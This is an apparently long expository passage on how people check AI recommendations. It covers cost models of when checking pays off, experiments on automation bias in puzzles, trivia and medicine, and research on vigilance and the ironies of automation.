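In many workplaces, the recommendation is already on the screen when a person starts, so nobody records the person's own first answer. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) study this simpler set-up for decisions with two options. They ask how much we can learn from the share of recommendations a person accepts, which they call adherence.

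How often a user accepts an AI's recommendations does not by itself determine how accurate her decisions are. If the AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a user accepts 70% of its recommendations, her accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which ones she accepts. If she cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, her accuracy will average 58%, which is worse than the AI alone.

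Accuracy on its own can mislead too. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine someone who accepts half of this AI's recommendations at random and is right half the time. Two kinds of explanation each raise her accuracy to 60%. With the first, she accepts only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, she accepts 90%, and every recommendation she rejects is one she should have accepted. Her accuracy is the same in both cases, even though her choice of which recommendations to accept is as good as it could be in the first and as bad as it could be in the second.

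They also prove two results about checking. First, if the AI is right more than half the time and the person cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, overriding it will not improve accuracy on average. Second, a person who overrides the AI more than twice as often as it errs will do worse than the AI alone, however skilled she is. For example, an AI that is 90% accurate makes 10 mistakes in 100 recommendations. If the bookkeeper overrides 21 of them, then even if she corrects all 10 mistakes, she also makes 11 correct recommendations wrong, so she ends up with 11 errors instead of 10.

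### A rule for checking

To include the cost of the bookkeeper's time, suppose the AI is right with probability p. When she checks an invoice, she catches a share h of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct recommendations. Each mistake that gets through costs L, and each check costs c.

The AI is wrong on a share 1 − p of the invoices, and by catching a share h of those she saves (1 − p)hL per invoice on average. But it is right on a share p of them, and by overturning a share f of those she loses pfL. Checking pays if the difference is more than the check costs:

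(1 − p)hL − pfL > c

If checks were free, the L would cancel out and the condition would become:

h/f > p/(1 − p)

The left side describes the checker and the right side describes the AI. A 95% accurate AI makes 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the checker must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. For a 99% accurate AI, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

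Now put in some illustrative numbers. Let h be 0.6, f be 0.02 and L be $1,000:

| AI accuracy | Saved by catching errors | Lost by overturning correct answers | Net gain per invoice, before the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $60.00 | $18.00 | $42.00 |
| 95% | $30.00 | $19.00 | $11.00 |
| 99% | $6.00 | $19.80 | −$13.80 |

If the AI is 95% accurate, she should check each recommendation as long as checking takes less than $11 of her time. If it is 99% accurate, she should not check even if her time is free. In a thousand invoices, a 99% accurate AI makes 10 mistakes. She would catch 6 of them but spoil about 20 correct recommendations, even though she wrongly overturns only one in fifty. If checks are free, they are worthwhile only when the AI is less than 96.8% accurate, and if each check costs $5, that threshold falls to 96%. For her checks to help at 99% accuracy, she would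 have to overturn fewer than one in 165 correct recommendations.

Schemmer and colleagues' measures show how such numbers could arise. Suppose that when the AI is wrong, her own first answer is right 75% of the time, and she sticks to it in 80% of those cases. Then h is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Suppose that when the AI is right, her own first answer is wrong 10% of the time, and she fails to switch in 20% of those cases. Then f is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Her RSR and RAIR are both 0.8, which looks respectable, but if the AI is 99% accurate, her final answers are less accurate than the AI's.

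The calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, whether it came from the AI or from her. It also assumes that she checks every invoice and corrects every error she catches. The assumption about corrections is safe when there are only two options, but not when she has to find the right total herself. Finally, the calculation keeps h and f fixed while the AI improves, which may be wrong in either direction. The errors that remain in a better system could be harder to spot, or she could become more reluctant to overrule a system with a good record.

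### When losses differ

In this calculation, high stakes alone are not a reason to check. If L rises to $100,000 and the AI is 99% accurate, checking loses $1,380 an invoice instead of $13.80, because her own mistakes also become more expensive. The stakes favour checking only when missing an AI error costs more than wrongly overruling the AI.

That is often true. Let M be the cost of an AI error she misses and W the cost of overturning a correct recommendation. The rule becomes:

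(1 − p)hM − pfW > c

Suppose that paying a false invoice costs $1,000, while holding a good one costs $50 in phone calls and late fees. The AI's recommendations to pay and to hold are each right 99% of the time. A reviewer who checks a "pay" recommendation may prevent a $1,000 loss and risks only a $50 one by holding a good invoice, so checking saves an average of about $5 per invoice, before counting the cost of the check. If she checks a "hold" recommendation, she may save $50 but risks losing $1,000 by paying a false invoice, so checking loses an average of $19.50. She should therefore check only the invoices the AI recommends paying and leave the others on hold, even though the AI's accuracy and her own skill are the same in both cases.

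The programmer answering permission prompts is in a similar position. Refusing a harmless command wastes a minute or two of her time, while approving a harmful one could lose the company's customer records. It is therefore reasonable for her to refuse quite a few harmless commands by mistake, and high accuracy in the agent is a weaker reason to skip checking than it was for the invoices when both kinds of error were equally harmful.

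### Checking only what looks suspect

The bookkeeper can also do better by checking fewer invoices. Suppose again that each mistake loses $1,000 and that the AI makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 invoices. Suppose she also knows that the AI is more likely to make mistakes on invoices from suppliers who have changed their bank details. Fifty of the invoices come from such suppliers, and those 50 contain 6 of the 10 mistakes.

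Among those 50, the AI is right only 88% of the time. Before the cost of checking, each check gains $54.40, so checking only those 50 gains the company $2,720, while checking all 1,000 loses it $13,800. Checking everything would catch about 6 of the AI's mistakes instead of 3.6, but she would make about 19 more mistakes of her own. This assumes that she judges suspect invoices as accurately as ordinary ones. If changed bank details made her so wary that she wrongly held more than about 8% of the good invoices among the 50, the gain would disappear.

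All of this depends on the AI's errors clustering in a group of invoices she can recognise. Schemmer and colleagues contrast such systematic errors with random ones, which have no identifiable pattern. If all the errors were random and undetectable, no group of invoices would be more suspect than any other. She should then always follow the AI if it is better than she is on average, and never if it is worse. Similarly, the history teacher could focus her checking on battles only after someone had learned that her chatbot was weak on them.

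### What attention is worth

Attention matters in these calculations only through its effect on h and f. Suppose the bookkeeper's manager tells her to be more critical. She reads each invoice more closely and catches 70% of the AI's errors instead of 60%, but she also wrongly overturns 4% of its correct recommendations instead of 2%. With a 95% accurate AI, her checking used to gain the company $11 an invoice, and now it loses $3.

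So the attention condition should also require that people can tell right output from wrong. Without that ability, being able to stay attentive and critical is no reason for them to rely on their own checking. A defender could reply that "critical" already includes this ability, since someone who objects to everything is merely suspicious. That seems fair, but it makes the condition harder to apply. People can usually tell whether they are tired or distracted, but they can't easily tell their own h and f. To measure those, someone has to test them on cases with known answers and count the results.

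The same is true of p. So even when routine checking loses money, the company may want someone to examine a sample of invoices thoroughly, for the same reason that the school tested its chatbot every month.

### Effort when the AI improves

So far we have treated the bookkeeper's skill as fixed, but how many errors she catches also depends on how hard she looks. Under the rule, she will probably look less hard as the AI improves, because with the numbers above, each extra percentage point of accuracy makes a check worth $6.20 less.

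This can make the final results worse even when the AI improves. Suppose she bears the $1,000 loss for every error she misses, never overturns a correct recommendation, and can choose how carefully to check. Catching a share h of the errors takes effort worth $62.50 × h² an invoice, so each further improvement is harder than the last. Her total cost is then lowest when h = 8(1 − p). With a 90% accurate AI, she catches 80% of the errors, and 2 mistakes in every 100 invoices get through. With a 95% accurate AI, which makes half as many errors, she catches only 40% of them, and 3 get through. With a 99% accurate AI, she hardly checks, but fewer than 1 mistake in 100 invoices gets through.

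She isn't being careless in this example. The combined cost of mistakes and effort falls from $60 to $40 an invoice when the AI improves from 90% to 95%, so the better AI is worth having. But a company that counted only the mistakes would think it had bought a worse system. If she bore only part of the loss, as most employees do, she would put in even less effort.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can give a decision either to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices fit the organisation's aims more closely than the person's do. The person has to put effort into learning what the options are worth, and needs a motive to do so. In the model, an organisation that wants this effort is more likely to give the person authority. It also invests less in making the AI reliable, and may adopt one that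 is biased. Deliberately choosing a worse AI can make sense if a better one would lead the person to stop learning about the options.

A better AI can lead to worse decisions even when relying on it saves no effort. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a decision-maker who gets her own evidence without effort. She wants to be right, but she also cares how she looks next to the AI. If she is right, she would rather be right alone, and if she is wrong, she would rather share the blame. Depending on how good she and the AI are, her best strategy is to ignore the AI, copy it, or combine its advice with her own judgement. As the AI improves, she can switch abruptly from combining to copying, and so stop using her own evidence. Either the wish to be right alone or the wish to share blame is enough to produce this result.

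To apply their formulas, suppose the bookkeeper is checking doubtful invoices, 60% of which are genuine. Her own judgement is right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She scores 1 for being right, −1 for being wrong when the AI is also wrong, and −3 for being wrong when the AI is right, because then her manager asks why she ignored the system. If the AI is slightly less than 75% accurate, she scores highest on average by holding an invoice only when both she and the AI suspect it, and she is right about 81% of the time. If the AI is slightly more than 75% accurate, she scores highest by copying it, and she is right only about 75% of the time. She stops using her own judgement to avoid the penalty for being wrong alone, even though it is still more accurate than the AI's.

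Lagziel and Tsodikovich point out that whoever sets the payoffs can change which strategy she chooses. If her manager treated a mistake the same way whether or not the AI had also made it, she would keep combining the two judgements until the AI was about 86% accurate, when copying it would give equally good results.

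## Do people check AI answers, and what makes them check more?

Whether checking was worth the bookkeeper's time depended on how many of the AI's errors she caught and how many of its correct recommendations she overturned. Those figures were invented, but psychologists have begun to measure real ones. In most experiments, they plant wrong answers among an AI's right ones and count how often people reject each kind.

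### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, the preprint that introduced the term "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

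In the first of their three main experiments, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT on each puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. This second group opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

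People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right where its answer was correct and 31.5% where it was wrong. These figures include puzzles where they never opened the chat. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77.0 out of 100, against 65.3 for people working alone. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

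The 79.8% figure probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves. More than half the answers from people working alone were wrong, so some participants who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. We can't tell how many, because the researchers didn't ask for an answer before the chat. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about one puzzle in seven, is a safer measure of the harm.

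At these rates, access to the AI raises average accuracy once the AI is right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. If it is right on a share r of them, average accuracy is 71.0r + 31.5(1 − r), which at that threshold equals the 45.8% people got right alone. With an AI that was right half the time, people would get about 51% right, better than alone, while still accepting most of its mistakes.

This assumes that people behave the same way however reliable the AI is, but they may not. People who kept catching its errors might stop opening the chat, and people who had used a 95% accurate AI for a month might stop thinking about the puzzles at all. If behaviour did stay the same, people using an AI that was right 90% of the time would reach 67% accuracy, compared with 90% if they copied all its answers. Much of that gap would come from puzzles where they never asked the AI.

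### Pay, feedback and a timer

Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. But the timer did not make them noticeably more willing to accept bad advice. They opened the chat about as often as the others, and when it was wrong they followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people without a timer.

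In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

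The bookkeeper's rule for free checks gives a rough measure of how much better. The group without pay or feedback was 1.6 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, so overruling the AI would improve their accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 62% of the time. For the group with pay and feedback, the ratio was 5.4 and the threshold about 84%. These thresholds are on the high side, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may not find the right one.

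Pay and feedback also improved people's own reasoning, and this changes how good the AI has to be:

| Group | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong | Access to AI helps once it is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% of puzzles |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% of puzzles |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% of puzzles |

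People who were trying hard got 64.2% right without the chatbot, so their accuracy had further to fall when it misled them. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with about 12 for people with no pay or feedback. The third experiment measured accuracy without AI on only one puzzle per person, so the thresholds are approximate, but they suggest that an attentive person needs a better AI than an inattentive person does before it helps.

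Because participants got pay and feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The feedback may account for much of the effect, since it let people discover that the chatbot was often wrong. Few jobs offer similar feedback. A bookkeeper may not learn for weeks, or ever, that she paid a false invoice.

### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

People who doubt both their own answer and the AI's can decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still decline when an AI is available. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

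In Study 1b, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, by saying "I don't know", leaving a blank or typing nonsense. People who could consult the AI declined 3% of the time. In Study 4, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%, so the change did not depend on people choosing to ask.

People with the AI also got fewer answers right. Without payment, they were correct on 9.2% of questions across Studies 2 to 4, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so some of them must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without the AI. In Study 2, people with the AI rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

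The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for declining to answer. In Studies 3 and 4, a reminder of these terms appeared with every question.

| Study | Payment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
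| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment raised the accuracy of people with the AI by 5 to 7 percentage points in every study. It also led them to consult the AI less. In Study 3, for example, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But payment did much less to restore "I don't know" answers. Among people with the AI, it had no detectable effect on the rate of these answers in Study 2 and raised it by about 6 percentage points in Studies 3 and 4. By these averages, a paid participant in Study 3 lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it, while someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

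Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was usually wrong, relying on it can't be sensible delegation. That doesn't seem to follow, because the participants didn't know how often it was wrong. When the researchers tried the questions on better-known chatbots, these often answered all but the hardest correctly, so someone used to such a chatbot had some reason to expect a right answer. Guo and colleagues warn against inferring a bad decision from a bad outcome. But a person who knew that language models are weak on details that few people write about could have suspected from the questions that the AI might get them wrong.

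The study also doesn't show what happens when an AI is usually right, because the researchers tested only one that was almost always wrong. All the questions were about films, and the payments were small. The researchers did not record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked for another one elsewhere.

### Do professionals check more?

People may check AI answers less when they have little stake in the task, as with film trivia. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without evidence of automation bias used experts on tasks suited to their work. Experiments on crowdworkers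 may therefore exaggerate how readily professionals accept AI errors.

In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues, including a team at Microsoft Research, published a survey of 319 knowledge workers about how they think when they use generative AI. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, people relied on AI more when they were short of time or knew little about the subject, and their reliance also depended on how important they thought the task was to their job.

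These are people's own accounts of their thinking, which can be as mistaken as the programmers' confidence in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The survey's finding about time also gets little support from experiments. The timer in Shaw and Nave's study did not make people follow wrong answers more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent either, although the bias occurred in only about 7% of cases, which may be too few to reveal a difference. People under pressure may ask the AI more often without believing its answers more readily, or they may wrongly remember relying on it most on their busiest days.

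Experiments that give experts wrong suggestions provide stronger evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They rated how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale, with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

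Experience helped more in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at brain scans, including some on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. In 30 readings of those scans, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 19 times without the AI but only 7 times with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 both with and without the AI. The difference between the two studies may come from the task, or from chance, since the aneurysm comparison had only 30 readings at each level of experience.

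Training people about AI does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The group whose recommendations contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

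That average covers all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether these physicians would have done better without it. The AI's error rate was also very high, at half the cases, compared with 30% of the later mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. A doctor who used such a poor system for a month would presumably notice its errors, but the physicians in the trial had only six cases.

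Professionals can also reject too much AI advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of an AI that warned clinicians about possible mistakes in their notes. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious alerts and rated 91.8% of its outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. The clinicians had met the patients and may have known things that the notes left out. Even so, encouraging them to be more sceptical would probably have done harm.

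Other specialists seem to have used AI well. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of an AI's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the AI caught most of these, and the combination made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild. The cardiologists were also reporting them to researchers, so they may have looked harder than they would in ordinary practice.

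### Critical people who are tired

The programmer who approved the bad command at half past five knew how to read a file path but was too tired to do it. Zuin and Donadel (2026), in *From Critical Thinking to Passive Acceptance*, looked for a similar pattern among 332 Italian university students who used generative AI. They asked how often the students used its output unchanged in six kinds of study task. The students also completed separate questionnaires on their disposition to think critically and on decision fatigue, which is mental exhaustion that makes decisions harder.

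Tired students were not, in general, more likely to use AI output unchanged. But when students revised a text or asked for feedback on their writing, those with a more critical disposition accepted less output unchanged only if they reported little fatigue. The results for these two tasks remained statistically significant under every correction the researchers applied for testing six tasks at once. The results for making quizzes and searching for information remained significant only under the most lenient correction. When students generated ideas or text, fatigue made no detectable difference to the link between critical disposition and accepting output unchanged.

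This gives some support to the idea that a person can be critical in general but not at a particular moment. But the effects were small, and the data came from a single survey, which can't show that fatigue caused them. Using output unchanged is also a poor measure of uncritical acceptance, because the text revision item included spelling and punctuation, and a student can read a corrected comma and rightly leave it alone. Among the most tired students, the more critical ones accepted more revisions unchanged, which we wouldn't expect if fatigue merely weakened critical thinking.

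Researchers also disagree about whether decision fatigue affects people's work. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* examined the judgements of nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line and found no evidence of the effect. The nurses' work is difficult and repetitive, and nobody could arrange for the easy calls to come first. It is closer to a programmer's long day than a questionnaire is, although the nurses were not checking an AI.

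### Telling people more

Developers have often tried to improve checking by having the AI explain its answers, with disappointing results. The highlighted words in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment did not help people resist wrong advice. Communications of the ACM describes a 2021 study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments also gave reasons for its wrong answers. People who don't test an explanation may take it as a sign that the AI knows what it is doing.

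Changing people's attitudes to AI may not be enough either, because knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't tell them which suggestions are wrong. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, tested whether influencing how radiologists felt about AI before they used it would affect their errors, and found no significant difference. A pilot could easily miss a modest effect, though.

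A warning about a particular answer looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

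The rating was an average of ratings from three other language models, not ChatGPT's rating of itself, so it requires running three more systems for every case. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that current models can't reliably express their uncertainty and tend to sound confident even when they are making things up. Users may also respond to the wrong signals, such as length. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases* cites a 2025 experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which people trusted longer answers more, but in the paper's own data, longer answers tended to be less safe.

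A traffic light shows a physician where errors are more likely, as changed bank details did for the bookkeeper. But it also gives her something new to trust. If all three models miss the same error, the light is green and she has less reason to check than she would without it. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure, and it did not test what happens when the light is wrong for months.

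### Making people think first

Another approach is to require people to answer before they see the AI's answer. This would at least make them think about the question first, and in Marcoccia's experiments it might have preserved some of the "I don't know" answers that were lost. The hotel experiment worked this way. Participants who had started with the right answer gave in to wrong advice far less often than Shaw and Nave's participants followed the chatbot's errors. But the tasks were different, and people in the hotel experiment also rejected most of the right advice when their own answer was wrong.

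People who answer before seeing the AI's advice are likely to reject some good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it when moving halfway would be more accurate. They may also defend an answer once they have committed to it. Answering first also means doing the whole task, which removes most of the time saved by using AI. A clinician might accept this for a doubtful diagnosis, but hardly for each of 150 messages.

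Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested cognitive forcing functions, which are obstacles that interrupt a quick decision, such as a checklist or a timer that delays the user's response. Communications of the ACM reports that, in a test with 200 crowdworkers, participants performed better with these obstacles than with explanations when a simulated AI gave wrong suggestions, but they disliked the obstacles. In its review of this research, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) likewise notes that the interventions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

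The people who benefited most from the pauses had a strong "need for cognition", meaning they tend to enjoy thinking hard. They probably need the pauses least, since Ibrahim and colleagues report that users with less need for cognition are more likely to overrely on AI.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. A permission prompt is a kind of forced pause, and Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. A timer can make the programmer wait ten seconds, but she may look at her phone while she waits. Pauses might last better if they were rare and came only before actions such as deletions, but this would again require a system that recognises dangerous actions.

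### Making answers easier to check

People may check so little partly because checking is hard work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. The medical education review reports that clinicians and other users defer to AI more as its answers become harder to confirm independently.

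This may be why explanations help so little. The title of a paper by Fok and Weld, which Guo and colleagues cite, states the problem: *In Search of Verifiability: Explanations Rarely Enable Complementary Performance in AI-Advised Decision Making*. Complementary performance means that a person and an AI do better together than either alone. An explanation can describe how the AI reached its answer without helping anyone check whether the answer is right.

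Suppose the bookkeeper's AI recommends holding an invoice because it looks like a duplicate. If it highlights the supplier's name and the total, she knows what influenced the recommendation, but she still has to search the accounts. If it shows her the earlier invoice beside the new one, she can compare the two in seconds, which should help her catch wrong recommendations without making her reject more of the right ones. Telling her to be more critical might make her reject more of both.

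She still has to look, and many participants in *Usable Is Not Enough* did not intend to. Some answers also give her nothing to compare. When the AI recommends paying an invoice because it found no duplicate, it has no second invoice to show her, and she would have to search the accounts herself to learn whether it had missed one.

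## Can a person keep watch over a system that rarely fails?

Most experiments on checking are short, and the AI in them is often wrong, as it was for the physicians in Pakistan. At work, people supervise AI for much longer, and it usually fails much less often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the agent.

A programmer who asks a chatbot one question knows to pay attention when the answer appears. When she supervises an agent for an afternoon, almost everything she looks at is fine, and an error may come at any moment or not at all. She must know enough to recognise an error, and also keep looking after hours of finding none.

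### The clock test

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why radar operators in British aircraft were missing German submarines. He devised a test in which people watched a hand move round a blank clock face in small, equal steps. About 12 times every half hour, according to Gizmodo, the hand jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a button. At one step a second, that is roughly one step in 150.

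Mackworth published the results in 1948. Detection fell by 10 to 15% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. They use "vigilance" to mean sustained watching, which is closer to monitoring than to the readiness to react that Hauswald has in mind.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. An employer therefore can't expect to satisfy the attention condition by telling staff to stay alert. But watching a clock hand is very dull, and a programmer reading varied commands may stay attentive for longer.

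Researchers still disagree about what declines. Suppose that at nine o'clock a programmer stops 80% of an agent's harmful commands and wrongly stops 2% of its harmless ones. By eleven she stops only 60% of the harmful ones. The change in her false alarms helps to show what has happened:

| | Harmful commands stopped | Harmless commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At nine o'clock | 80% | 2% |
| At eleven, if she needs more evidence before objecting | 60% | 0.4% |
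| At eleven, if she is worse at telling harmful from harmless | 60% | 2% |
| At eleven, if she isn't looking a quarter of the time | 60% | 1.5% |

The table uses signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to tell two things apart as d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. At nine o'clock, d′ is 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9. If she only becomes more reluctant to object, d′ stays at 2.9. If her false alarms stay at 2%, d′ falls to 2.3.

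In 1963, one pair of researchers concluded that watchers became more reluctant to report a problem, and another pair concluded that they became less able to detect one. Klein and Feltmate say that later researchers have challenged the evidence for a loss of ability, partly because false alarms are so rare in many studies. They add that a watcher who sometimes stops looking would be hard to distinguish from one who had become both more reluctant and less able. The choice of remedy depends on the cause. A programmer who is reluctant to flag harmful commands might improve if she learned that they were more common than she thought, while one who has stopped looking probably needs a rest.

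### Why rare errors are easier to miss

The signal on Mackworth's clock was gone in a moment. A permission prompt stays on the screen until the programmer answers it, so it is more like a medical scan, which a radiologist can study for as long as she likes. But people also miss rare things in images that stay on the screen. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%.

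People miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those are the worst figures, and rarity doesn't explain every miss, since some tumours and weapons are hard to see however common they are. But real targets are also rarer than those in most experiments. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every thousand women.

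People seem to give up searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and their minds also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer targets.

Part of the effect may be reasonable. Someone who knows that errors are rare should want stronger evidence before objecting, since unwarranted objections can do harm, as they did when the bookkeeper second-guessed a 99% accurate AI. But this only justifies people who look at the evidence of an error and find it weak, not a programmer who approves a command without paying attention.

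### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument that automation makes supervision harder is from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where computers had taken over the routine control of temperatures and flows.

She begins with the designer, who may see the human operator as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

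People are bad at keeping watch. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's work, says that even a highly motivated person can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

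Even if the operator never got tired, she would have trouble supervising the computer. The company installed it because it controls the plant better than she can. It may weigh more factors than she can, and faster, so she cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why her judgement should settle which ones to accept.

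Taking over from an automated system is difficult because physical skills fade without use, and so does knowledge that a person seldom needs to recall. An expert who has spent years watching may therefore have become a beginner again. She also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. She doesn't know what the plant has been doing, and when she is responding to an alarm, she can't spend half an hour finding out. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

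Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Their operators don't get the regular practice that frequent alarms would provide.

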